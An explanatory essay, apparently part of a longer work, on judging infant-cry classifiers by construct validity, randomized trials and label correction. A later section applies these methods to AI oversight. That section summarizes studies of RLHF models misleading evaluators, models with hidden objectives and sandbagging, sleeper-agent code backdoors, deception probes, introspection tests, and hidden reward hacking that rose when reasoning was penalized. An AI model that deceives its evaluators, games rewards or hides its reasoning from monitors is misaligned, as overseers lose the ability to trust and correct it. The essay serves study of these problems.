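When a program's alarms can be checked against a diagnosis, we can work out how often they would be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 newborns screened have a brain injury. The program would catch about 18 of them and raise false alarms for 196 of the other 980, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The program might still be worthwhile where no trained doctor attends the birth.

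The diagnosis isn't perfect either. Onu and colleagues point out that "mild" is a very broad category, and that 16% to 52% of mild cases reportedly later develop neurodevelopmental problems. But doctors can examine those children again later. *Listening deeper*, a study of preterm babies, cites research that links unusual cries to later developmental delays. Follow-up can test such links, but it can't establish whether a baby was hungry during a particular cry.

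Checking the program's answers against a diagnosis also doesn't show how it reached them. The babies who had lacked oxygen came from intensive care, while the healthy ones typically came from ordinary nurseries, so the program could have learned to recognize the sounds of intensive care. Onu and colleagues used software to isolate the cries, which reduces this risk. Comparing injured and uninjured babies who were all in intensive care would reduce it further.

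Other teams are using cries to detect other illnesses. The review *Advancements in biomarkers and machine learning for predicting of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* cites 95.3% accuracy at telling cries linked to respiratory distress syndrome, a breathing disorder of newborns, from cries linked to conditions such as sepsis. *Distinguishing Between Healthy and Unhealthy Newborns Based on Acoustic Features* (Lahmiri, Tadj and Gargour, 2025) trained networks to tell healthy newborns from unhealthy ones. These programs may have learned irrelevant clues too, but doctors can check the diagnoses.

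### A network of predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to judge a test of a construct, their term for a quality nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Hunger was one of their examples. They wrote that a scientist who studies hunger almost certainly means more by it than "elapsed-time-since-feeding", which ignores how much energy the animal has used.

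Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a measure by whether it behaves as the theory of the construct predicts. Hunger, for example, should grow with time since the last feed, make a baby turn its head to look for the breast and drink more, and fade once the baby has drunk enough. They called a web of such connections a nomological network. Each connection gives a prediction that could fail, and passing many of these tests justifies calling something a measure of hunger.

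In one of their examples, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, and these near-zero correlations are as useful as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

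If a "hungry" score is unrelated to how much milk babies drink, the score may be bad, milk intake may be a poor sign of hunger, or the theory may be wrong. One failed prediction therefore rarely shows that the claim is wrong, but researchers should reject it after repeated failures.

A measure can also become better than the standard people first used to judge it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It proved so much more regular than touch that they came to trust it more. A cry classifier trained on parents' labels could in principle become more accurate than those labels. If it predicted milk intake better than the parents' guesses did, we would have a reason to prefer the classifier when the two disagreed.

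Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a measure is instead of declaring it valid. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. They say a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct,'" however much evidence accumulates.

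### Tests that a hunger detector could fail

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity. For a program that gives each cry a "hungry" score, four of them lead to these tests:

| Kind of evidence | Test | Result that would count against the program |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent: the score agrees with other signs of hunger | Compare it with whether the baby looks for the breast and how much milk it then drinks | The score is unrelated to both |
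| Discriminant: the score doesn't merely follow something else | Repeat the comparison among cries that listeners rate as equally distressed | The relationship disappears |
| Known-group: the score differs between groups that should differ | Compare cries shortly before a feed is due with vaccination cries from babies who have just fed | The vaccination cries score as high or higher |
| Predictive: the score forecasts something that hasn't happened yet | Use it, along with the time since the last feed, to predict how much the baby will drink | The time alone predicts just as well |

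Parents could measure how much a baby drank by weighing it before and after the feed. Some babies always drink more than others, so it would be best to compare each feed with that baby's own average.

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence when both rely on the same misleading cue. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their scores correlated 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Only the comparison with an independent outcome, the exchange of contact details, revealed this shared mistake. For cries, milk intake could be the independent outcome, provided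 whoever weighs the baby doesn't know the cry's score.

Discriminant evidence should show that a "hungry" score measures something other than general distress, the main rival explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a similar problem in tests of AI models. Statistical methods borrowed from psychology extract "abilities" from many test scores, but the strongest one is often a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns addressed this by including size in the analysis. Cry researchers could likewise include a distress rating and see what the "hungry" score still explains.

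Groups known to differ in a trait should score differently on a test of it, but their scores should overlap. Cronbach and Meehl warn that an intelligence question whose answers correlated 0.95 with schoolchildren's ages would be suspect, because some younger children should do better than some older ones. Similarly, a "hungry" score that almost perfectly matched the time since the last feed would probably be measuring only that time.

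### The procedure in order

A team that wanted to claim its program detects hunger could proceed as follows:

1. **Name the target and its rivals.** "Hungry" could mean that the baby needs milk or that a parent would write "hungry". The rivals include general distress, the time of day, and the sound of a particular baby or room. For each one, the team should write down in advance what result would favor it over hunger.
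2. **Write down the provenance of every label**, including what the labeler could see and whether they knew the program's answer.
3. **Hold out whole babies and whole sessions** to prevent leakage.
4. **Compare the program with one that never hears the cry.** It should get only the context, such as the baby's age, the time of day and the time since the last feed. Parents already have this information, so the sound is useful only if it adds something.
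5. **Test it on cries with a known cause**, such as vaccinations.
6. **Intervene**, by assigning soothing actions at random and seeing which ones work.
7. **Let the program answer "unknown"**, and report how often it does.
8. **Word the claim** to match the tests the program passed.

Allowing a program to answer "unknown" means it doesn't have to guess when it is unsure, but it can make the accuracy figure misleading. A program that labels 100 of 1,000 cries and gets 90 right is 90% accurate on those cries, but it leaves parents without an answer for the other 900. Before seeing the test results, the team should decide how confident the program must be to give an answer. Otherwise the team could choose whichever cutoff gave the best score.

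### Assigning the remedy at random

In the intervention test, an app could record its prediction when a baby starts crying, without showing it to the parents. The app would then choose at random whether they should first offer a feed or a cuddle. They would try that for five minutes, and if the crying continued, they would do whatever they thought best. Parents would skip the test whenever the baby seemed ill or they didn't want to wait. Software that detects crying, without access to the prediction, would record whether the crying had stopped.

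Suppose feeding stops 70% of the cries that the app classified as "hungry" and 70% of the others. The classification then doesn't help parents predict whether feeding will stop a cry. If the figures are 80% and 60%, it does help, because feeding is more likely to stop the cries classified as "hungry".

With 100 fed episodes in each group, the standard error of that 20-point difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.063

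and the 95% confidence interval is 20 ± 12.4 points, or about 8 to 32. The app is therefore very unlikely to owe the whole difference to luck, but its size is uncertain. If both groups came out at 70%, the interval would run from about −13 to +13 points, so a modest real effect could still exist. If the true rates were 75% and 65%, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. These calculations treat the episodes as independent, so the team should recruit many babies instead of recording a few of them over and over.

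The app might have found the babies who are easiest to calm, whatever the parents do. The episodes that start with a cuddle can test this. Suppose the results, with 100 episodes in each cell, are:

| Share of cries that stopped | App's prediction: "hungry" | Any other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fed first | 80% | 60% |
| Cuddled first | 60% | 60% |

Feeding works 20 percentage points more often when the app predicts hunger, while cuddling works equally often whatever the prediction. This is the expected pattern if the app detects a need for food. If cuddling had also worked 80% of the time when the app predicted hunger and 60% when it didn't, the app would only have been detecting which babies calm down easily. But the difference between the feeding and cuddling results is harder to estimate than either result alone. Its interval is 20 ± 18.4 points, which only just excludes zero. To reduce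 the margin to the ± 12.4 points for feeding alone, the team would need about 220 episodes in each cell.

The app could also get this result from the time since the last feed, without using the sound at all. Suppose it has access to a log of feeds. Feeding stops 85% of cries when the last feed was more than two hours ago and 55% when it was more recent, regardless of how the baby sounds. If five-sixths of the cries labeled "hungry" and one-sixth of the others come after the longer gap, feeding will stop 80% of cries in the first group and 60% in the second. To rule this out, the team should compare the two groups using cries with about the same time since the last feed.

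Even a clear success wouldn't show how accurate the app is about hunger, because working that out requires knowing how often feeding calms babies who aren't hungry. If feeding calms 80% of the babies in the "hungry" group and 60% of those in the other group, the experiment can't distinguish between at least two explanations. If feeding stops 90% of hungry cries and 60% of others, then two-thirds of the "hungry" group were hungry and none of the other group were. If feeding stops every hungry cry and 40% of others, then two-thirds of the "hungry" group were still hungry, but so were a third of the other group.

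The test also cannot separate a need for milk from a need to suck. Adding a pacifier as a third option would help. If "hungry" predicted success with a pacifier as well as with a feed, the app would probably be detecting something other than hunger.

### What a sample of trusted labels adds

Sometimes people can get trustworthy labels for only a few cases. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains how economists can use such a sample to correct the labels that AI models give to huge collections of text and images. The method doesn't require the model to be accurate, or even unbiased.

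A wet diaper makes a good example because parents can check for one. Suppose an app classifies 30% of 10,000 cries as coming from babies with wet diapers. Parents check the diaper during 200 of these cries, chosen at random as they happen. In this sample, the app's answer is "wet" for 64 babies (32%), but only 44 diapers (22%) are wet. The app's figure is 10 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 cries is 30 − 10 = 20%. In general,

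estimate = average prediction for all cries + average of (truth − prediction) for the checked cries

If the app wrongly flagged 24 dry diapers and missed 4 wet ones, the 95% interval is about ± 5.0 points. The 200 checks alone would give ± 5.7, so this app helps only a little. If the app made only 4 mistakes of each kind, the interval would shrink to about ± 2.8. A bad app makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the model is reasonably accurate.

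The random choice is essential because if parents checked only when they smelled something, the sample wouldn't show how the app performs on other cries. The sample should also cover every group that researchers plan to compare. Pita cites a study in which language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the errors varied with who was being interviewed, and some were large enough to create a pattern that wasn't in the interviews. An app whose mistakes differed between younger and older babies could likewise create a false trend with age.

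For hunger, the labels in the sample would themselves be doubtful. Dell and Rambachan warn that researchers can't correct arbitrary errors using labels that also contain arbitrary errors. In the invented household where parents always try feeding first, 40% of the crying babies are hungry, but the parents write "hunger" 72% of the time. A perfect app would report 40%, and correcting that figure with a random sample of the parents' labels would wrongly raise it to about 72%.

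Without a random sample of trusted labels, researchers must rely on assumptions about how the model makes mistakes. One approach, used by Dawid and Skene, combines at least three measurements and assumes their errors are independent given the truth. Dell and Rambachan think this is usually implausible for AI models, which resemble one another and tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers can instead assume a limit on how strongly the errors are related and report a range of answers. They should then say how far the assumption would have to fail to overturn their conclusion.

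Another approach uses trusted labels from a different setting. Suppose that in one group of homes, half the crying babies have wet diapers, and the app flags 80% of the wet diapers and 20% of the dry ones. Then 80% of the diapers it flags are wet, as are 20% of those it doesn't flag. In a new group of homes, where nobody checks the diapers, the app flags 32% of the crying babies. What share of all the crying babies in these homes have wet diapers?

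Researchers could assume *outcome stability*, meaning that flagged and unflagged diapers are each as likely to be wet in the new homes as in the old ones. The share of wet diapers is then 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or about 39%. Or they could assume *measurement stability*, meaning that the app flags the same proportions of wet and dry diapers as before. The share of wet diapers, θ, then satisfies 0.32 = 0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ), so θ is 20%. The two assumptions give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two from the same data.

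Dell and Rambachan consider measurement stability plausible when the hidden state physically produces the signal, as burning crops produce the smoke in a satellite image. Crying seems closer to this case, since being wet might affect how a baby cries. Families who change diapers more often would have fewer wet babies, but this would not change how wetness affects crying. A different phone or a noisier home could still violate the assumption.

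### Is construct validation itself sound?

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, examine how researchers validate questionnaires about well-being. They accept the basic logic that a good measure should fit with everything else we know, but object that researchers are too free to decide which correlations are "plausible".

Nearly everything seems to correlate with well-being, including money, health, work and relationships. Researchers could declare two questionnaires valid even if relationships appeared to matter more than money on one and less on the other. They can't use statistics to choose between the two without a theory of what well-being is. Alexandrova and Haybron also criticize PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, because a statistical procedure selected its items, keeping "attentive" and "alert" but leaving out joy, sadness and anxiety. They want researchers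 to consider whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it is supposed to measure.

Cry research could easily go wrong this way. Suppose one "hungry" score mostly tracks elapsed time and another mostly tracks distress. Both would probably correlate somewhat with the time since the last feed, looking for the breast, and milk intake. If the team had predicted only a positive correlation with each of these measures, both scores would pass. Schimmack adds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

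Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, offers a partial reply by arguing that validity comes in degrees, and that people can start with a rough concept, build a test, and use the results to improve both. A test with low validity therefore doesn't show that the concept is worthless. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, similarly distinguishes whether a measure captures a construct from whether the construct is legitimate. For example, a failed hunger detector would give us no reason to doubt that babies get hungry. But "fussy" may not name a single state, in which case no program could detect it.

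This reply defends the method in principle, but "degrees of validity" could become an excuse for any disappointing result. Researchers can better guard against that by writing down numerical predictions before collecting the data, including the results that would favor each rival explanation. Random assignment also leaves them much less room to explain away a finding that feeding works equally well whatever the app predicted. Hunger is an easier target than well-being because people broadly agree on what it does to a baby. The philosophical objection is much harder to answer for loneliness.

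### Matching the claim to the evidence

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies this way of thinking to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. The paper recommends stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence.

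Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When researchers rebuilt it with new photographs, models scored about 11% to 14% lower, but the models that did better on the original photographs still did better on the new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which model classifies images better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be right on other images.

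A claim that something can't be predicted also needs evidence. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 models predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out, using data from more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. That doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable, because the dataset may have been too small or left out something important. The same caution applies to the Saint-Étienne program's 36%, since larger models given longer recordings of most of the same babies later reached 41% to 46%.

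The claims below about a cry classifier are ordered from modest to ambitious. Each needs its own evidence and the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Matches parents' labels on unseen babies | A test on babies and sessions that weren't in the training data, with a score well above that of always giving the most common answer |
| Matches parents' labels in new homes | A test on recordings that another team collected with other phones and labeled by the same rule |
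| Gets useful information from the sound | Better results than a program that knows only the context, such as the time since the last feed |
| Predicts whether feeding will stop the crying | Random assignment of feeding and cuddling, with parents unaware of the prediction |
| Detects a need specific to feeding | A larger effect on feeding than on cuddling or a pacifier, at the same level of distress and time since the last feed |
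| Detects hunger | Agreement with milk intake and other signs, low scores for just-fed babies who cry from a needle, and similar results from independent teams |

The claim that an app "helps parents" isn't on this scale because, as with Cry Translator, the app's advice could calm babies even if it chose its answers at random. To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign families to the real app, a version with random answers, or no app, then compare how long the babies cry. By including families without an app, they could check whether the advice helps at all.

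## Supervising AI models on states nobody can observe

AI developers often train models on judgments that nobody has checked. They also try to detect states inside a model, such as an intention to deceive, but have no equivalent of weighing a baby before and after a feed. Research on infant cries helps with both problems, although models allow some experiments that would be impossible with babies.

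### What a preference label records

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge the chatbot's answers, for example by choosing the better of two. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

A preference label, like a parent's "hungry" tag, records what the person who gave it believed. Sometimes that belief is all that matters. If a user prefers the shorter of two poems, nobody can show that the user is mistaken. But an evaluator who prefers a program because it seems to work can be wrong about whether it works.

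*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how a program that imitates such people scores it. For infant cries, these would be whether the baby is hungry, the parent's label, and the classifier's output.

Let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

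share of answers approved = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

The share of answers that evaluators approve follows the same formula as the share of crying episodes that parents label "hunger", with correct answers in place of hungry babies. Suppose half the answers are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 77.5% although the model is right no more often than before. A developer who sees only the approvals can't tell this increase from a real improvement.

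### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a model to tell its evaluators what they have missed. The paper describes a hypothetical system in which a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening.

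The model may still have the missing information. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano's summary of a talk on the problem, posted by Gerlach, gives the example of a video model that computes the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. A model "knows" something in this sense if its internal activity contains the information and the model uses it.

The 2021 report's running example is a vault with a diamond inside. Developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal activity, but they can label training cases only by what they conclude from the camera footage. This training could produce a direct translator, which gives the answer encoded in the model's internal activity, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the camera would give.

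| What happens | Evaluator's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | There | There | There |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | There | Gone | There |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two, both reporters score 100%, and adding more such cases would never distinguish them. This is another failure of identifiability. If 20 of 1,000 training cases are like the bottom one, the human simulator still scores 100% but the direct translator scores 98%, so training would favor the human simulator. Similarly, training on parents' labels would favor a program that predicted what parents write over one that detected hunger perfectly.

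Training might still produce a direct translator, for instance because reporting a fact the model already uses is simpler than working out what a person would conclude. But a model trained on huge amounts of human writing already has a lot of information about what people conclude. Methods that avoid the evaluator's labels, such as contrast-consistent search and Internal Coherence Maximization, can find somebody's consistent opinion instead of the truth.

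Developers could also stage some thefts themselves and label those cases "gone" even though the camera shows a diamond. This would help only with the kinds of deception that developers can stage. It would penalize a reporter that imitates someone watching the camera. A reporter that imitates the developers would avoid the penalty, because they know about the staged thefts, and it could still miss a trick they hadn't thought of.

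### An experiment on convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They used tasks with known answers, hid the answers from the evaluators, and compared the same models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a small language model got a question about a long passage with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

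The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions. For programming, they gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Passing the two tests correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

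| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the top row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The trained reading models invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

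Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage. In a rerun with the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

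Chandna and colleagues then repeated the ChatbotArena version of the reading task with a newer model that saw the full passage and reasoned in writing before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up at the expense of the truth.

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests counts against this. When they cut text from the passages again but kept the newer model and the written reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance, but they still didn't see reward rise as accuracy fell. The missing text explains why the models didn't become more accurate, but the older model or the lack of written reasoning may also have contributed to the misleading behavior. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming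 problems had also lost some text.

The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't check a long document. That is true of some evaluators, but the 2024 paper hadn't mentioned it. The people in the study did approve more wrong answers, but the models had learned from a judge with no access to the facts, much as a classifier that gets only the sound of a cry has no access to the time of the last feed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training with such a judge, but weak evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

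### Planting a state to find it again

Vaccination cries are useful because researchers know when the needle went in. Researchers similarly plant a state in an AI model by training it to have a particular goal, belief or habit, then check whether a detector, or a person who hasn't been told what it is, can find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Three of them found it. The fourth could only exchange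 messages with the model, while the others could also examine its internal activity and training data.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. Every team also got a model with a hidden objective, so the audit doesn't show how often a team would "find" one in an ordinary model. Similarly, a study that tested a pain detector only on vaccination cries wouldn't show how often it reports pain when there is none.

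*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) filled this gap by including models that didn't sandbag. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably.

Even a detector that finds every planted state may miss natural ones. Researchers had earlier built a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in its instructions. A simple probe of the model's internal activity could identify the flawed programs with an AUC of 99.3%. In the same 2024 paper, Wen, Zhong and colleagues improved the probe and tried it on their own RLHF-trained model, whose flawed programs nobody had planted, but it did little better than chance.

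They conclude that success in detecting planted deception may not carry over to the natural kind. That is quite possible, but their RLHF-trained model may have had nothing for the probe to find. A small model that writes a faulty program may have failed to write a correct one, with no internal sign of the fault. The sleeper agent's flaws followed a trigger, so its internal activity had to differ between good and bad programs. Without knowing whether the RLHF-trained model represented its programs as faulty, we can't tell whether the detector failed or was right to find nothing.

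The planting itself can also fail. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns models trained on made-up documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. When researchers showed one of these models examples of its own reward hacking and asked what it thought of them, it was more positive than an ordinary model. The same was true when they presented the examples as another model's work, so by that measure the planting had worked.

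The researchers had hoped the belief would also prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in unrelated ways, but it didn't. The training may have changed what the model says about reward hacking without giving it a belief that guides its behavior. The theory that such a belief would protect the model could also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl's advice applies to planted states too. Before researchers treat a planted belief as a known answer, they need to confirm that it has several of the effects a belief should have.

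### Why deception detectors are hard to score

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to detecting deception is the lack of trustworthy labels. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Researchers need definitely deceptive and definitely honest examples to score a detector, and Smith and colleagues think there aren't yet enough of them.

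An animal can mislead others without trying to. A stick insect fools predators only because of how its body looks. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It might be trying to deceive its owner, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is clearly skeptical, learned habit is the better explanation.

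Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem in a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or just acquired a habit of writing critically about those groups. The summaries could be identical either way, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

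Role-play causes another problem. Chatbots rarely deceive people of their own accord, so researchers often put them in a fictional situation that encourages it. If the model then says something false, it may only be following an instruction to play a dishonest character, like an actor who plays a liar without trying to deceive the audience.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Suppose a model normally answers that a bridge is safe, but answers that it is unsafe after reading an invented inspection report. If the model has accepted the report, its new answer is honest, and a researcher who takes the original answer as the model's real belief would wrongly label the new one a lie.

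Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model represents as false, which avoids the question of intent but still requires them to establish what the model believes. They could also take labels from the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for the models of 2025 but may stop working later. They expect planted deception and examples found in ordinary use to raise the same difficulties about belief and motive.

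Researchers who report high scores have a reasonable case too. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple probe on a model's internal activity to distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones, and got AUCs between 96% and 99.9% on several datasets. When they set the probe to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would be very unlikely to do this. In other areas of machine learning, detectors trained on simple examples have also often worked on harder ones, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

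But some of the deceptive responses came from fictional scenarios, so the high scores may partly measure how well the probe recognizes role-play. A detector trained on role-play might also work on strategic deception, but to check this, researchers would need confirmed examples of strategic deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probe did not perform well enough to serve as a robust defense.

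The rarity of deception would also be a problem. Suppose 100 of every million responses are deceptive. A detector that catches 97% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 97 deceptive responses and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be correct. People could still use the detector to choose which responses to examine, if they had another way to recognize deception.

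### Asking the model

Unlike a baby, a language model can answer questions about itself. But its training data includes many descriptions of how people report their thoughts, so the model can produce a convincing report with no connection to what is happening inside it.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) compare two kinds of self-report. They argue that a model's description of the process behind its own "creative" writing is not a valid example of introspection. But they accept a minimal form of introspection in a case where a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are.

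Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied the idea of a planted state to self-reports. These experiments, which he first reported in 2025, work as follows:

1. Record the model's internal activity while it reads text with some property, such as being all in capitals.
2. Subtract the activity for ordinary text. The remaining pattern represents the concept "all caps".
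3. Add this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation.
4. Tell the model that researchers may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before the pattern could have affected any earlier words in its answer, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected a concept at a suitable place and strength.

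Lindsey requires a model's report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. This influence must not pass through words the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state. Otherwise, injecting the concept "love" might only make the model more likely to say "love" when asked what it is thinking about. Lindsey didn't show directly that models meet this last requirement, but asking a model whether anything unusual is present gives indirect evidence, because the injected concept doesn't by itself supply the answer "yes".

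The later experiments rule out some simpler explanations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The visible text was the same with and without the injection. To name the concept, the model had to give its number in a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to say words related to the concept wouldn't have helped. Injected concepts had an average effect of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random patterns of the same strength. The researchers suggest "concept-specific intervention reporting" as an alternative name, which is clumsy but implies less than "introspection".

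*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows why trials without an injection are essential. The researchers tested Gemma3-27B, a model whose internals anyone can examine, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, the model reported an injected thought in about 40% of the trials that had one, twice the rate of Claude Opus. But it also reported one in 42.3% of the trials that had none, so its reports could not be used to tell whether a thought had been injected. After the training, it made no false reports when asked the standard question.

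Checkpoints from a different model, OLMo, show when in training this change happened. The model gained the ability from training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and not from training to imitate good answers. When the researchers shuffled which answer in each pair was the preferred one, the ability almost disappeared. Preference labels can therefore give a model an ability that none of the evaluators had in mind.

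The assistant version made no false reports, but at one strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. Parts of the model produce "no" by default, and an injection has to suppress them before the model says "yes". If half of the trials contain an injection, one is almost certainly present after a "yes", but a "no" lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%. The probability of an injection is then 90% after a "yes" and 28% after a "no".

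A model's denial that it has a hidden goal may therefore be very weak evidence. Training can teach a model to deny having internal states in general, which would make the denial likely whether or not it has the goal. An injected concept is also an artificial disturbance, and noticing one doesn't mean a model can identify its ordinary motives.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it didn't belong, then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity just before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's report depended on its earlier internal state, as a genuine report should, but Lindsey had chosen the word both times. So a report can depend on an internal state and still give the wrong cause for what the model did.

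### When training changes the sign

People can also learn about a model's motives by reading its written reasoning. If a model writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the code, a person or another program can catch the reward hacking. But the reasoning can lose this value if training rewards or punishes its content.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning during training (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Anyone who judged the model by those words would have concluded that it was becoming much more honest.

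However, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions themselves. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

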